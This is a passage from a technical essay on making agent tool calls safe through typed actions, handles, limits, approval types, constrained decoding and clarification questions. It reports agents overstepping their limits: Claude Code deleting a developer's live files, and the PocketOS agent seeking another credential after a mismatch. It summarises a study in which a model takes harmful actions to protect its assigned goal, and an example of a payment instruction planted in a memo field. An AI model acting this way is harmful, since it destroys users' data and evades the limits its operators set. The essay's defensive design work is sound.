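If the action is a free string, the model can write "clean up", which the adapter then has to interpret. A closed list of actions prevents that, but it still permits a deletion with a new size and a resize without one. Defining deletion and resizing as separate operations, each with its own fields, prevents both errors. A closed list also needs an option such as "none of these". Without one, a model whose case is not on the list may choose the nearest wrong value, especially under constrained decoding, which rules out any text that breaks the schema.

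The sketch leaves out the volume. It should be identified by a handle, which is a reference that trusted software has issued for an existing object, rather than by a name that the model writes.

```
before  delete_volume(volume: string)          "old-db", "vol-17", "the old one"
after   delete_volume(volume: VolumeHandle)    a handle issued for this task
```

The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a server that creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes back each time it adds an item. The specification advises server developers to make such identifiers opaque, because a model can guess identifiers that have a visible pattern. For example, a model that has seen `vol-17` can easily write `vol-18`. Identifiers should have a stated lifetime, and an unknown or expired one should produce an error that explains the problem.

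The same guidance says that "a handle is a name, not a capability". Knowing the handle should not count as proof of permission, so an authenticated server should check the caller's authority on every call. MCP also passes handles as ordinary strings. A general schema can't distinguish an issued handle from an invented one, so the server has to look it up.

The environment belongs in the type as well.

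```
before  delete_volume(volume: VolumeHandle, environment: "staging" | "production")
after   delete_staging_volume(volume: StagingVolumeHandle)
```

The "before" version relies on the model's label, which can be wrong, as it was for vol-22. In the "after" version, the model no longer supplies the label. The software issues staging handles only for volumes that the account's inventory lists under staging. Deleting a production volume becomes a separate operation, which the harness doesn't have to offer.

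Operations that act on several objects need an explicit upper bound.

```
before  delete_volumes(name_contains: string)
after   delete_staging_volumes(volumes: list of 1 to 3 StagingVolumeHandle)
```

A search pattern can match more than its author expected. For example, "old" could match the production database. If the call takes a list of handles instead, the software knows how many volumes it will affect before deleting any. The schema's author should set both the minimum and maximum length of that list. The minimum matters because some systems treat an empty filter as matching everything, and a model allowed to choose its own maximum could write a million. Even with a limit of three volumes per call, ten calls can delete thirty, so the gate has to keep a running total for the whole task.

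Optional fields often hide a decision that nobody has made.

```
before  delete_staging_volume(volume: StagingVolumeHandle, keep_backups?: true | false)
        (an absent value means false)
after   delete_staging_volume(volume: StagingVolumeHandle, backups: "keep" | "delete")
```

In the first version, backups are deleted if the model's output doesn't mention them. A model may still fill in a required field with a guess, but the guess is then in the record, where the gate or a person can check it. A default does less harm if it is the cautious option and the software writes it into the record before the check.

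### Money, limits and approval

A number needs a unit. An amount of 200 might mean 200 dollars, 200 euros, or two dollars if the payment service counts in cents.

```
before  pay(amount: number, payee: string)
after   pay(amount: USD, payee: SupplierHandle)
```

Marron (2025), in *Trustworthy-by-Construction Agentic APIs*, develops a payment interface from this starting point. His research proposal would extend Bosque, a programming language whose design makes automated analysis easier, into a language for describing the operations open to an agent. The example is a function called `transfer`, which takes an amount in US dollars, a source account and a payee. Marron then adds conditions that software can check before the transfer runs:

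- The amount must be above zero.
- It must be no more than 100 dollars. A later version replaces the fixed figure with a payment limit that comes from the context in which the agent is running, so the limit can differ between users and the model does not supply it.
- The call must have permission to use the source account.
- A payment above the limit may go ahead only if the system's list of events contains the user's explicit approval of that payee and amount.

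These conditions appear in the definition that the model reads, whereas a conventional interface might put them in separate documentation. Marron expects this to help models as well as protect users. He reports that in preliminary experiments, models such as Gemini 2 and GPT-4 had a roughly 20% higher success rate when writing code for the basic Bosque interface than for its TypeScript equivalent. The models are old and the result comes from a proposal to develop the language, so it is only weak evidence that agents do better with stricter types.

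One example in the proposal also shows an error that the types don't catch. The user asks the agent to send Tom half of a lunch bill. A model reads the amount from Tom's payment request as a plain number, and the script then turns that number into a US dollar amount. If the bill was in euros, the result has the right type but the wrong currency. To prevent this, the model has to read the currency from the payment request along with the number.

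The sketch also doesn't restrict who can be paid. Marron imagines Tom jokingly writing an instruction in the memo field to pay him $1,000. The limit would stop that payment, but a request for a smaller sum could succeed. The approval condition also stays true after the first transfer, so an identical second transfer would pass.

An approved action should therefore be a different type of object from a proposed one.

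```
before  execute(action: Deletion)            with a field: status = "approved"
after   execute(action: ApprovedDeletion)    which only the gate can create
```

The essay *Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?* works through this change in Rust for an agent that saves information to permanent memory. In the first version, the function that saves data accepts a `ProposedWrite`, and every programmer who calls it has to remember to run the validation function first. In the second, the saving function accepts only an `AdmittedWrite`. Code elsewhere in the program can't construct one directly and has to submit the proposal to an evaluation function, so the program does not compile if someone forgets that step.

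The essay connects this technique with "parse, don't validate", a principle Alexis King set out in a 2019 essay of that name. Validating a value means checking it and passing it on unchanged, so later code can't tell whether it was checked. Parsing, in King's sense, means converting it into a value of a new type, which can exist only if the check succeeded. Turning the string "vol-17" into a staging handle is an example of parsing.

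The compiler enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one. An approved object also stays the same when the facts behind it change. If Alice approves a write and leaves the company the next day, the object still passes type checking. The protection also applies only within the program. When one service sends an approved action to another, the action travels as text, which anyone able to contact the receiver could imitate, so the receiver needs its own evidence of approval.

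### The three volumes again

Applied to the invented account, the rules change which volumes a mistaken call can delete:

| What the tool accepts | vol-17 | vol-18 | vol-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any command, as a string | can delete | can delete | can delete |
| Any volume identifier | can delete | can delete | can delete |
| A staging handle | can delete | can delete | cannot delete |
| A handle for a staging volume with no writes in 30 days | can delete | cannot delete | cannot delete |

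The table assumes that the credential allows all three deletions. A tool that takes any string can delete every volume and do anything else the credential allows. Requiring a volume identifier rules out the other operations, but the tool can still delete any of the three volumes. With the staging handle, the model cannot express a request to delete vol-22, even if it misreads the name "old-db".

vol-18 remains at risk because the staging handle expresses no more than the word "staging" in the user's sentence. A narrower type, limited to volumes that nobody has written to for 30 days, would exclude vol-18. It does so by building one meaning of "old" into the tool. A user who really wanted to delete the volume created first would find that the agent couldn't do it, which is inconvenient but costs no data. The property can also change after the software issues the handle. If a program writes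 to vol-17 in the meantime, the adapter has to notice before it deletes the volume.

### Shells, browsers and generated code

General-purpose tools specify their effects in free text, or in something even harder to inspect. Raw SQL is one example, and Marron calls giving it to an agent "a recipe for disaster". The `execute_sql` tool in the MCP specification has a separate field for the region where the query should run, which network equipment can read to route the request. But the query itself, which may read a table or destroy it, is a plain string.

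| Interface | What the gate receives | What else determines the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tool | An operation and its handles | The adapter's code and the state of the object |
| Shell | A line of text | Variables, the current folder, links between folders, stored credentials |
| Browser | Clicks and keystrokes | Window layout, timing, which field is active |
| Generated code | A program | Its inputs and everything it can reach |

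A deletion reported in September 2026 shows how misleading the text can be. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-option data, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. Ten went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the files for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files.

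The agent wrote its own Python script to remove the old mirror. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script was meant not to follow symbolic links, a common kind of pointer between folders. A junction is a different kind, so the script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror and 48,218 were live. These accounts rely on one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer on the site.

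The developer's instruction was clear, and a person reviewing the script would have seen a precaution against almost exactly this accident. The script's effect depended on how the disk's folders were linked, which the script did not show. In another case, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "fatal variable collision", a clash between two uses of the same name.

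A typed action alone would not have been enough. A call to delete the old mirror could name the right folder, and an adapter with the same bug would still have followed the junctions. But a team writes an adapter once, and can test it on folders that contain junctions and run it under an account without permission to change the live files. The agent wrote its script for this one task and ran it on the developer's only working copy.

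An upper bound might also have helped, depending on how the software applied it. The mirror held 7,332 ordinary files, so a limit of 8,000 would have exposed the problem if the adapter had counted everything it was about to delete. A count that stopped at the junctions would have been 7,332, which is within the limit. If the software had applied the limit only by stopping after 8,000 deletions, it could still have deleted thousands of live files.

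The script also destroyed most of the local history kept by Git, the version-control system. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could no longer restore their contents. Deleting a file from a Git repository usually looks reversible, but here the script also deleted the records needed to undo it. Recovery also depended on the tool used. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that, according to Claude Code's documentation, the product's built-in undo covers edits made with its own file tools but not files deleted through shell commands.

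Browsers and other graphical interfaces pose a similar problem. An agent that works from screenshots may send only a click at a certain position, and its effect depends on what is on the screen at that moment. Zhu and Cai describe the choice between typed calls and graphical control as a trade between "explicit semantics and interface coverage". Graphical control works with old or proprietary software that has no usable API, but it makes what the agent is trying to do much harder to check automatically.

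### The cost of a closed vocabulary

One objection to closed vocabularies is that they make agents less useful, since people value agents partly for handling jobs that nobody planned for. The Model Context Protocol maintainers see a similar split among their users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as a hindrance and rely on sandboxes, while businesses want more annotations than the protocol offers. About 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, so some people accept a less capable agent in exchange for a firmer limit.

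Defenders of typed actions reply that only consequential actions need them. An agent can search, draft, write code and run tests with general tools, then use typed actions to delete a volume, publish a change or send a payment. This is a good but incomplete answer. The agent keeps most of its flexibility, and the number of types depends only on how many consequential operations it performs.

But the reply holds only if the general tools can't cause consequential effects, and the 48,000-file case shows how easily that condition can fail. The agent was supposed to work on copies, where a shell would have been a reasonable tool, but the shell could reach the live files through the junctions. If the agent's account had had read-only access to the live folder, the same script would have left the files intact. Sandboxes and typed actions therefore complement each other. The sandbox confines the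 general tools, and the typed actions provide the few permitted ways to affect anything outside it.

The same applies to systems that use typed calls where they exist and a browser everywhere else. Zhu and Cai argue that both routes need the same policy and provenance records, or the browser becomes a way around the controls. Since a gate often can't determine what a click will do, it is safer to log the browser in with an account that lacks the consequential permissions.

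The objection is still partly right, because some consequential actions will have no type and a person will have to perform them by hand. That is a small burden for a company whose agent deletes staging volumes every week, because the same few operations keep coming up. It is much larger for a consultant whose agent works on an unfamiliar system every day, since writing a type may take longer than doing the job. It is then tempting to add one tool that can run any command with the same credential, but the agent can use that tool to bypass all the typed tools.

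## Getting the model to fill in a typed action

Once a team has written its types, the model has to turn the user's sentence into a record of one of those types. Developers can ask for the record in the prompt, use a provider's function-calling interface, or use constrained decoding, which enforces the schema as the model generates its output. All three can produce the same record for vol-17, but they differ in what happens when the model's most likely reply does not fit the schema.

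### Three ways to obtain a record

The simplest method is to put the schema in the prompt, ask for a matching record and run a validator on the reply. This works with any model, and the validator rejects a reply that breaks the schema before the action runs. How often replies break the schema depends on the model and the schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, and each model produced 11 to 14 valid records. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading commercial models much longer records to fill in from PDF documents, and the output was valid in 107 of 210 attempts.

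In function calling, the harness sends a list of tools along with the user's sentence to a model that the provider has trained to write tool calls. By default the model can also reply in prose alone, for example with a question about which volume the user means. Many providers let the developer force a call, which rules out such a reply.

Constrained decoding works at a lower level, by restricting each token the model generates. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do this with a grammar compiled from the developer's schema. Developers who run an open model can do the same with tools such as XGrammar and Outlines.

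| Method | Where the schema takes effect | If the likeliest reply breaks the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and validate | In the prompt and in a check afterwards | The model writes it and the validator rejects it |
| Function calling, not strict | In the tool list and the model's training | The model can reply in prose or send a faulty call |
| Constrained decoding | At every token | The model writes something else that fits |

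### Constrained decoding, step by step

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding changes this in four steps:

1. **Compile.** Software turns the schema into a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them, or into a grammar, which can also describe records nested to any depth. For an identifier made of `vol-` and some digits, one state follows the hyphen and allows only a digit. The next state allows another digit or the closing quotation mark.
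2. **Mask.** The software finds the state that the text so far has reached, and gives probability zero to every token after which no valid record is possible.
3. **Renormalise.** It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. **Sample.** It picks a token, moves to the new state and returns to the masking step until the record is complete.

Write p(t | x) for the model's probability of token t after the text x, and V for the set of tokens that the schema allows there. The new probability q is

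q(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ p(u | x), summed over every u in V

for tokens in V, and zero for all others.

Most of the engineering difficulty arises because a model's tokens do not match the units of the schema, a problem that *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls token misalignment. One token may contain both the last digit of an identifier and the closing quotation mark, so the software has to work out which point in the schema each token in the vocabulary would reach.

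Current tools do this quickly. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took seconds. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that generation slowed by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

Every record the model completes this way satisfies the schema. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the content may still be wrong and that the model may not finish the record. For example, it can reach its length limit halfway through.

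### Why masking distorts the model's preferences

One might expect masking to preserve the model's own preferences among the valid records. In that case a valid record x would have the probability

p(x | valid) = p(x) / Σ p(x′), summed over every valid record x′

Masking token by token generally gives a different result. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits, where the valid strings are the 16 that start with 1, plus 00000. If the model assigns every string the same probability, 00000 should come up once in 17 times. But the mask allows either digit as the first token, so the model starts with 0 half the time. After that the mask allows only zeros, so 00000 comes up half the time.

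The mask allows 0 at the start because a valid string can begin with it, but doesn't adjust for the fact that only one in 16 of the strings beginning with 0 is valid. An exact method would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, without the mask, would go on to complete a valid record. Calculating that chance requires summing over all possible continuations, which is usually infeasible.

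In the invented account, this distortion could delete the production database. Suppose a carelessly designed tool accepts a volume's display name, which is the same as the identifier for vol-17 and vol-18 but is "old-db" for vol-22. Half the time, the model would fill the field with the user's phrase, "old staging volume", which is not a valid name.

| Text in the field | Model without constraint | Exact restriction to valid names | Token-by-token masking |
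|---|---|---|---|
| old staging volume | 0.50 | – | – |
| old-db | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| vol-17 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| vol-18 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

If "old" is a single token, the model writes it first with probability 0.55, usually as the start of the invalid phrase. The mask allows "old" because "old-db" starts the same way, then forces the model to complete that name. Random handles make this error unlikely because an ordinary description rarely starts the same way as a random handle.

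Özgü and colleagues train a small extra model to estimate the missing chance from the parser's state. On grammars for database queries and logical formulas, this brought the output four to five times closer to the exact distribution, by a standard measure of divergence. It took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking. They did not test it on tool calls.

Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once, need another method. If "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, choosing each character separately can produce "..". *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) describes a method that chooses the tokens for all positions jointly at each step. This raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool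 calls.

### What a missing option does

Even an exact method can only choose among the options that the schema contains. Suppose that, having read "delete the old staging volume", the model puts 0.60 on asking which volume the user means, 0.25 on vol-17 and 0.15 on vol-18. If the schema only has room for a deletion, 0.40 of the probability remains, and renormalising gives:

- vol-17: 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625
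- vol-18: 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375

The model now deletes a volume every time, and in more than a third of cases it deletes the one still in use. Software that always picks the most likely option would correctly choose vol-17 here, but the record does not show that the model's most likely reply was a question.

If the permitted options have a total probability of S, renormalising multiplies each option's probability by 1/S. When only one handle is permitted, a probability of 0.01 becomes 1. The finished record looks the same whatever S was, so the gate can't distinguish an option to which the model gave a high probability from one selected only because more likely options were excluded.

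It follows that a "none of these" value in a single field is not enough. The schema needs a variant for every kind of reply that could be the right one, so for a consequential action it needs a way to ask and a way to decline:

```
delete_staging_volume(volume: StagingVolumeHandle, backups: "keep" | "delete")
ask_user(question: string, candidates: list of 0 to 3 StagingVolumeHandle)
decline(reason: "no_match" | "not_allowed" | "other", explanation: string)
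```

These variants let the model ask a question, the option to which it assigned a probability of 0.60, but it still has to choose the right variant at the start. Once it has written `delete_staging_volume`, the mask requires a volume, even if the model would identify two matching volumes only at that point. This is a reason to let the model compare the volumes in free text before it begins the record.

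A model that has the option may not use it. Verma gave three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters BFCL requests that none of the available functions could serve. Qwen3-8B refrained from calling a function in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0%, and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on what the model can find out without asking.

### Valid records with wrong contents

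Several measurements from 2026 compare how often a record satisfies its schema with how often its contents are right. Chavan ran each of the 14 tasks without a constraint, with Outlines, and with XGrammar. Both tools brought every model to 100% validity, and accuracy mostly improved too. In one task, for instance, two models without the constraint wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. With the constraint, they wrote the correct number.

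The constraint could not add an action that the model left out. One task called for a web search followed by an email, but the smallest model wrote only the search, with or without the constraint. The schema required at least one call, so the incomplete answer was valid. Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls under XGrammar and received full marks, although its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a loss of accuracy on even simpler tasks. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions on arithmetic, logic and similar subjects in several output formats. Ray compared JSON requested only in the prompt with JSON enforced by the decoder. Enforcement raised validity from 61.5% to 100.0% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%.

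The share of records that were both valid and correct fell by only one point, from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the earlier correct answers were in malformed JSON that software could not use. The share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. This increase matters more for consequential actions, because software may execute a valid but wrong record, whereas a malformed one does nothing.

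Ray also tested a calendar tool with Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 requests. All calls were valid with or without the constraint, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under it. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model wrote a valid call for 180 minutes. All 104 failures under the constraint involved a wrong duration. The test therefore shows that a schema can badly reduce accuracy on one field, but it is weak evidence of how large the loss would be under another schema. One of the three models in the main test became more accurate under the constraint.

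Verma's BFCL tests used somewhat larger models. A function call counted as correct if it matched the expected function and arguments.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Valid (%), without → with constraint | Correct (%), without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan, Llama 3.2 1B with XGrammar | 1 billion | 78.6 → 100 | 77.1 → 98.6 |
| Ray, questions | 0.5–1.7 billion | 61.5 → 100 | 19.7 → 11.0 |
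| Ray, calendar | 1.5 billion | 100 → 100 | 91.5 → 48.0 |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 84.5 → 100 | 52.0 → 57.5 |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 100 → 100 | 55.5 → 55.5 |
| Verma, Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 100 → 100 | 54.5 → 54.5 |

Verma found that the schema did not affect the correctness of calls when a model already wrote valid ones. Qwen3-8B gained 15.5 points in validity but only 5.5 in correctness, probably because some of its malformed calls had been right in substance. Verma's notes omit the test software's version, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

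All the results in this table come from small open models, and those of Chavan and Ray from models of at most 4 billion parameters, so they don't show that a constraint would make a current frontier model choose a wrong duration. But the gap between validity and correctness persists in larger models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from 5,000 texts. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.9% of the time, but 82.5% of its values were correct. The best model got 83.0% of values correct.

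### Leaving room to reason

Researchers disagree about why structured output lowers accuracy. Verma attributes the loss to the decoder. On 200 grade-school mathematics questions, asking three open models for JSON changed their accuracy by only a few points in either direction. When the decoder enforced JSON, accuracy fell by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

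In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the accuracy loss to the prompt. They tested six open models on harder mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, in four output formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6.

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for most of Verma's decoder effect, and Lee and colleagues did not test it. Both tested Qwen3-8B, but they got opposite results from the request for JSON alone, which raised accuracy by 4.2 points on Verma's easier questions and lowered it by 9.1 points on competition mathematics. This is probably because the format does more harm when a question needs more working out. A team can't use either average to predict how much accuracy its own model would lose.

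Some models avoid most or all of this loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing when Lee and colleagues required JSON, even when they enforced the format. But the loss can be large when the format leaves no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the older GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text, but only 10% when the interface forced a function call, because it then wrote the arguments without any working.

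Both sides of the dispute support the remedy that Ray calls "reason free, constrain late". The model first works out its answer in free text or hidden reasoning, and the schema applies only to the final record. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) tested it on a simple letter puzzle with six Qwen models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Constraining the final JSON after the reasoning was complete raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points.

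### When a provider rejects the schema

Ferguson and colleagues provide the main evidence on how providers' own structured-output modes handle large schemas. Their benchmark has 35 PDF documents, including loan agreements, résumés and company accounts, and five schemas of 12 to 369 fields. They ran six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, first with the schema in the prompt and then with the providers' structured outputs. Validity fell from 51% with the prompt to 37% with structured outputs, even though structured outputs should guarantee validity.

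The résumé schema accounted for most of that fall, 26 of the 30 valid records lost overall. Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema standard, and all three rejected this schema in structured mode, so the models produced no valid résumé records. With the schema in the prompt, they had produced 26 out of 42. On the 369-field schema for company accounts, neither method produced a valid record.

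Where the providers accepted the schema, the results were mixed. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on loan agreements but rose from zero to 32.3% on research papers. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the grammar may draw the model's attention away from the document, but this is speculative, since separate software applies the mask.

Deleting a volume takes two or three fields, so these validity rates are weak evidence about typed actions. The rejections matter more. They at least happen before anything runs, but developers naturally respond by simplifying the schema until the provider accepts it. The gate then has to enforce any limit they removed, such as a maximum number of volumes.

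### The same conflict in three response formats

Format can also affect which action a model prefers. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct situations in which it could achieve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They wrote 94 of these conflicts as short fictional scenarios that contained all the relevant facts, and changed only the form of the answer:

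| Form of the answer | How the researchers read it | Share of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two labels | Probabilities of the two labels | 37.5% |
| A sentence describing the next action | Ten responses per conflict, classified by another model | 47.8% |
| One JSON tool call, from a list of five tools | Ten responses per conflict, classified by another model | 73.8% |

About 13% of the tool-call responses refused the harmful action, so the rise was not due to the lack of an option to refuse. The forced choice also named the harmful action and had the lowest rate, so naming it cannot by itself explain the rise. A slightly smaller share of responses made a clear choice with tool calls than with sentences, but far more of those that did chose the harmful action.

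In a different test by the same researchers, choice and call agreed almost perfectly. The model first answered a short forced choice, then made a tool call with that answer still in view. It made the harmful call about 98% of the time after a harmful answer and about 3% of the time after a refusal. The test offered only two actions, so the earlier answer nearly determined the call, whereas the scenarios had no such earlier answer.

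These results come from one model, released in 2024, and from conflicts designed to have no good resolution. Even with tools, the model took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs when it had to find the facts in a simulated mailbox, mostly because it never reached a decision.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that format barely changed how much emotional stories influenced a model's decisions. Eight models had to approve or deny requests that came with such stories, and the stories swayed them about equally little in JSON and in free text. The test measured how far a story moves a decision, so format could still shift the decision itself. A team that wants to know whether its agent would delete vol-18 should offer it the real tool schema in a test account rather than rely on asking it in a chat.

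### Validate, return the error, retry

When a record fails its check, a harness commonly sends the error back to the model and asks it to try again. This works well for errors of form. Of the 103 invalid outputs that Ferguson and colleagues got with the schema in the prompt, 31 had only an extra comma, which ordinary code could remove without another call to the model. Ray notes that retrying can fix invalid JSON but not a wrong answer in a valid record, because the check returns no error.

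The retry loop does harm when the model had good reason not to produce a valid record. Suppose the schema has no variant for asking a question, and the model replies "Which staging volume do you mean?" The validator reports that the field `volume` is missing. The model tries again, guesses vol-18, and the record passes validation.

With the earlier probabilities, the model outputs a question 60% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of three questions in a row is 0.6³, or about 0.22, so the model will have output a volume within three attempts in about 78% of cases. If the loop continues until a record passes, the final probabilities are 0.625 for vol-17 and 0.375 for vol-18, the same as if the decoder had ruled out the question from the start. Real attempts are not independent, and an error message saying that a volume is required probably makes a guess more likely.

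Denials by the gate can have the same effect. If the model proposes vol-22 and the error says that only staging volumes are allowed, the obvious next attempt is a staging volume, whether or not the user meant one. The harness should therefore treat different failures differently:

- **Errors of form**, such as a misplaced comma or a number written as text, can go back to the model. The harness should check that the new record keeps the same operation and object.
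- **Missing values and unknown handles** should lead to a lookup or a question to the user.
- **Denials** should end the attempt, and the user should see what the gate blocked.

The PocketOS agent did much the same outside any schema when it responded to a credential mismatch by looking for another credential.

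## Finding the object meant, and deciding when to ask

When a typed action lacks a value, the harness should try a lookup before asking a question, because a lookup usually takes less effort. Reference resolution, which turns a description such as "the old staging volume" into one existing object, should run separately from the step in which the model fills in the action. If the model interprets the description and writes the identifier in a single step, software cannot check whether the description also fits other objects.

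### From a description to one object

The step has four parts:

1. The model translates the description into a query, which is itself a typed record.
2. Software runs the query on the live inventory, not on a list that the model read earlier.
3. The software counts the matches.
4. If exactly one object remains, the software issues a handle. If none or several remain, it issues nothing, and the model cannot complete the deletion.

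"Staging" translates cleanly because it is a value of the environment field. "Old" does not, and its two readings produce different queries:

```
environment = staging                              vol-17, vol-18
environment = staging, no writes in 30 days        vol-17
environment = staging, earliest creation date      vol-18
```

Each of the last two queries returns exactly one volume. A model that tried only one reading would therefore get a handle, and the count would reveal nothing. Queries for the oldest or latest object are especially misleading, because they nearly always return one match. It is safer to let only exact field values narrow the list and to use a word like "old" just for describing the candidates. In the invented account that leaves two volumes, and the software should ask:

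> Two staging volumes could be the old one. vol-17 has had no writes for three months. vol-18 was created first, but a program wrote to it yesterday. Do you want to delete vol-17, vol-18 or neither?

The question uses facts from the inventory that distinguish the two volumes. If the user picks from a list, the software can convert the choice directly into a handle, without using the model to interpret a reply.

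Everyday tasks raise the same problem. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to attach a workout note to an email but has two, "workout plan" and "workout motivation". A search for "workout" finds both, so the agent should ask which one the user means. It should also ask when nothing matches. If the user types "vol-71" and no such volume exists, the software should list the volumes that do exist and let the user choose, even though vol-17 looks like the obvious correction.

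Some systems weigh the candidates by probability instead of counting them. *MIGU* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, keeps the smallest set of likely candidates that together hold at least 90% of the probability, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The robot asks one yes-or-no question, for example about colour or position, if that is worth more than acting at once. Dropping the less likely candidates would be dangerous for a consequential action. If one candidate had a probability of 0.90, the robot would drop the rest, treat that candidate as certain, and act without asking, despite a 10% chance that another was meant.

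### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a question, including the user's time and the delay. Acting costs pL on average and asking costs c, so the agent should act without asking only when

pL < c

which means that it must be more than 1 − c/L sure of its guess. If a question costs $2:

| Loss from a mistake | Certainty needed to act without asking |
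|---|---|
| $1 | None, so never ask |
| $20 | 90% |
| $200 | 99% |
| $5,000 | 99.96% |

With a loss of $1, even a guess that is sure to be wrong costs less than the question.

The loss also depends on which mistake the agent makes. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.625 to vol-17 and 0.375 to vol-18, as in the earlier example of a schema that doesn't let the model ask a question. Wrongly deleting vol-18 would cost $5,000, while wrongly deleting vol-17, which nobody uses, would cost $200.

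| Choice | Chance of being wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete vol-17 | 0.375 | $200 | $75 |
| Delete vol-18 | 0.625 | $5,000 | $3,125 |
| Ask | – | – | $2 |

Deleting vol-17 is much the better guess, but asking is still far cheaper.

The rule assumes that the user's answer is always correct. If users pick the wrong volume in 1% of their answers, a question about a $5,000 loss has an expected cost of $2 plus 1% of $5,000, or $52. The certainty needed to act without asking then falls to 98.96%, even though acting is no safer. In that case, reducing the loss, for example by delaying deletions for two days, helps more than refining the question.

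*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that uses a fuller version of the rule. A language model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's answers, updates the scores and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks a question only if the estimated improvement is greater than a penalty for asking.

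On ADAPT, a benchmark of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask, which satisfied 44%. A language model played the users, so the figures don't show how real people would respond.

REVOIR also takes into account that users can correct the assistant after it acts. When corrections take little effort, the assistant often acts without asking, because a correction can supply the same information as an answer to a question. That works for a draft email, but a correction can't restore vol-18 after it has been deleted.

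Other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that the answer to such a question may make no difference to the outcome. Suppose a system doesn't know which of two volumes to delete, or whether to delete it now or tonight. Asking about the time can remove as much uncertainty as asking about the volume, but only the question about the volume prevents the system from deleting the wrong one.

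*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to each argument of a tool call. Its system estimates how much a perfect answer about an argument would be worth, and penalizes questions that repeat earlier ones. It also separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. The user can best explain what "old" means, but the activity log is the best source for when a program last wrote to vol-18.

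Suri and colleagues also used the estimates as a training signal. This raised accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model correctly chooses between calling a tool, asking a question and saying that it can't help.

### How far to trust a model's confidence

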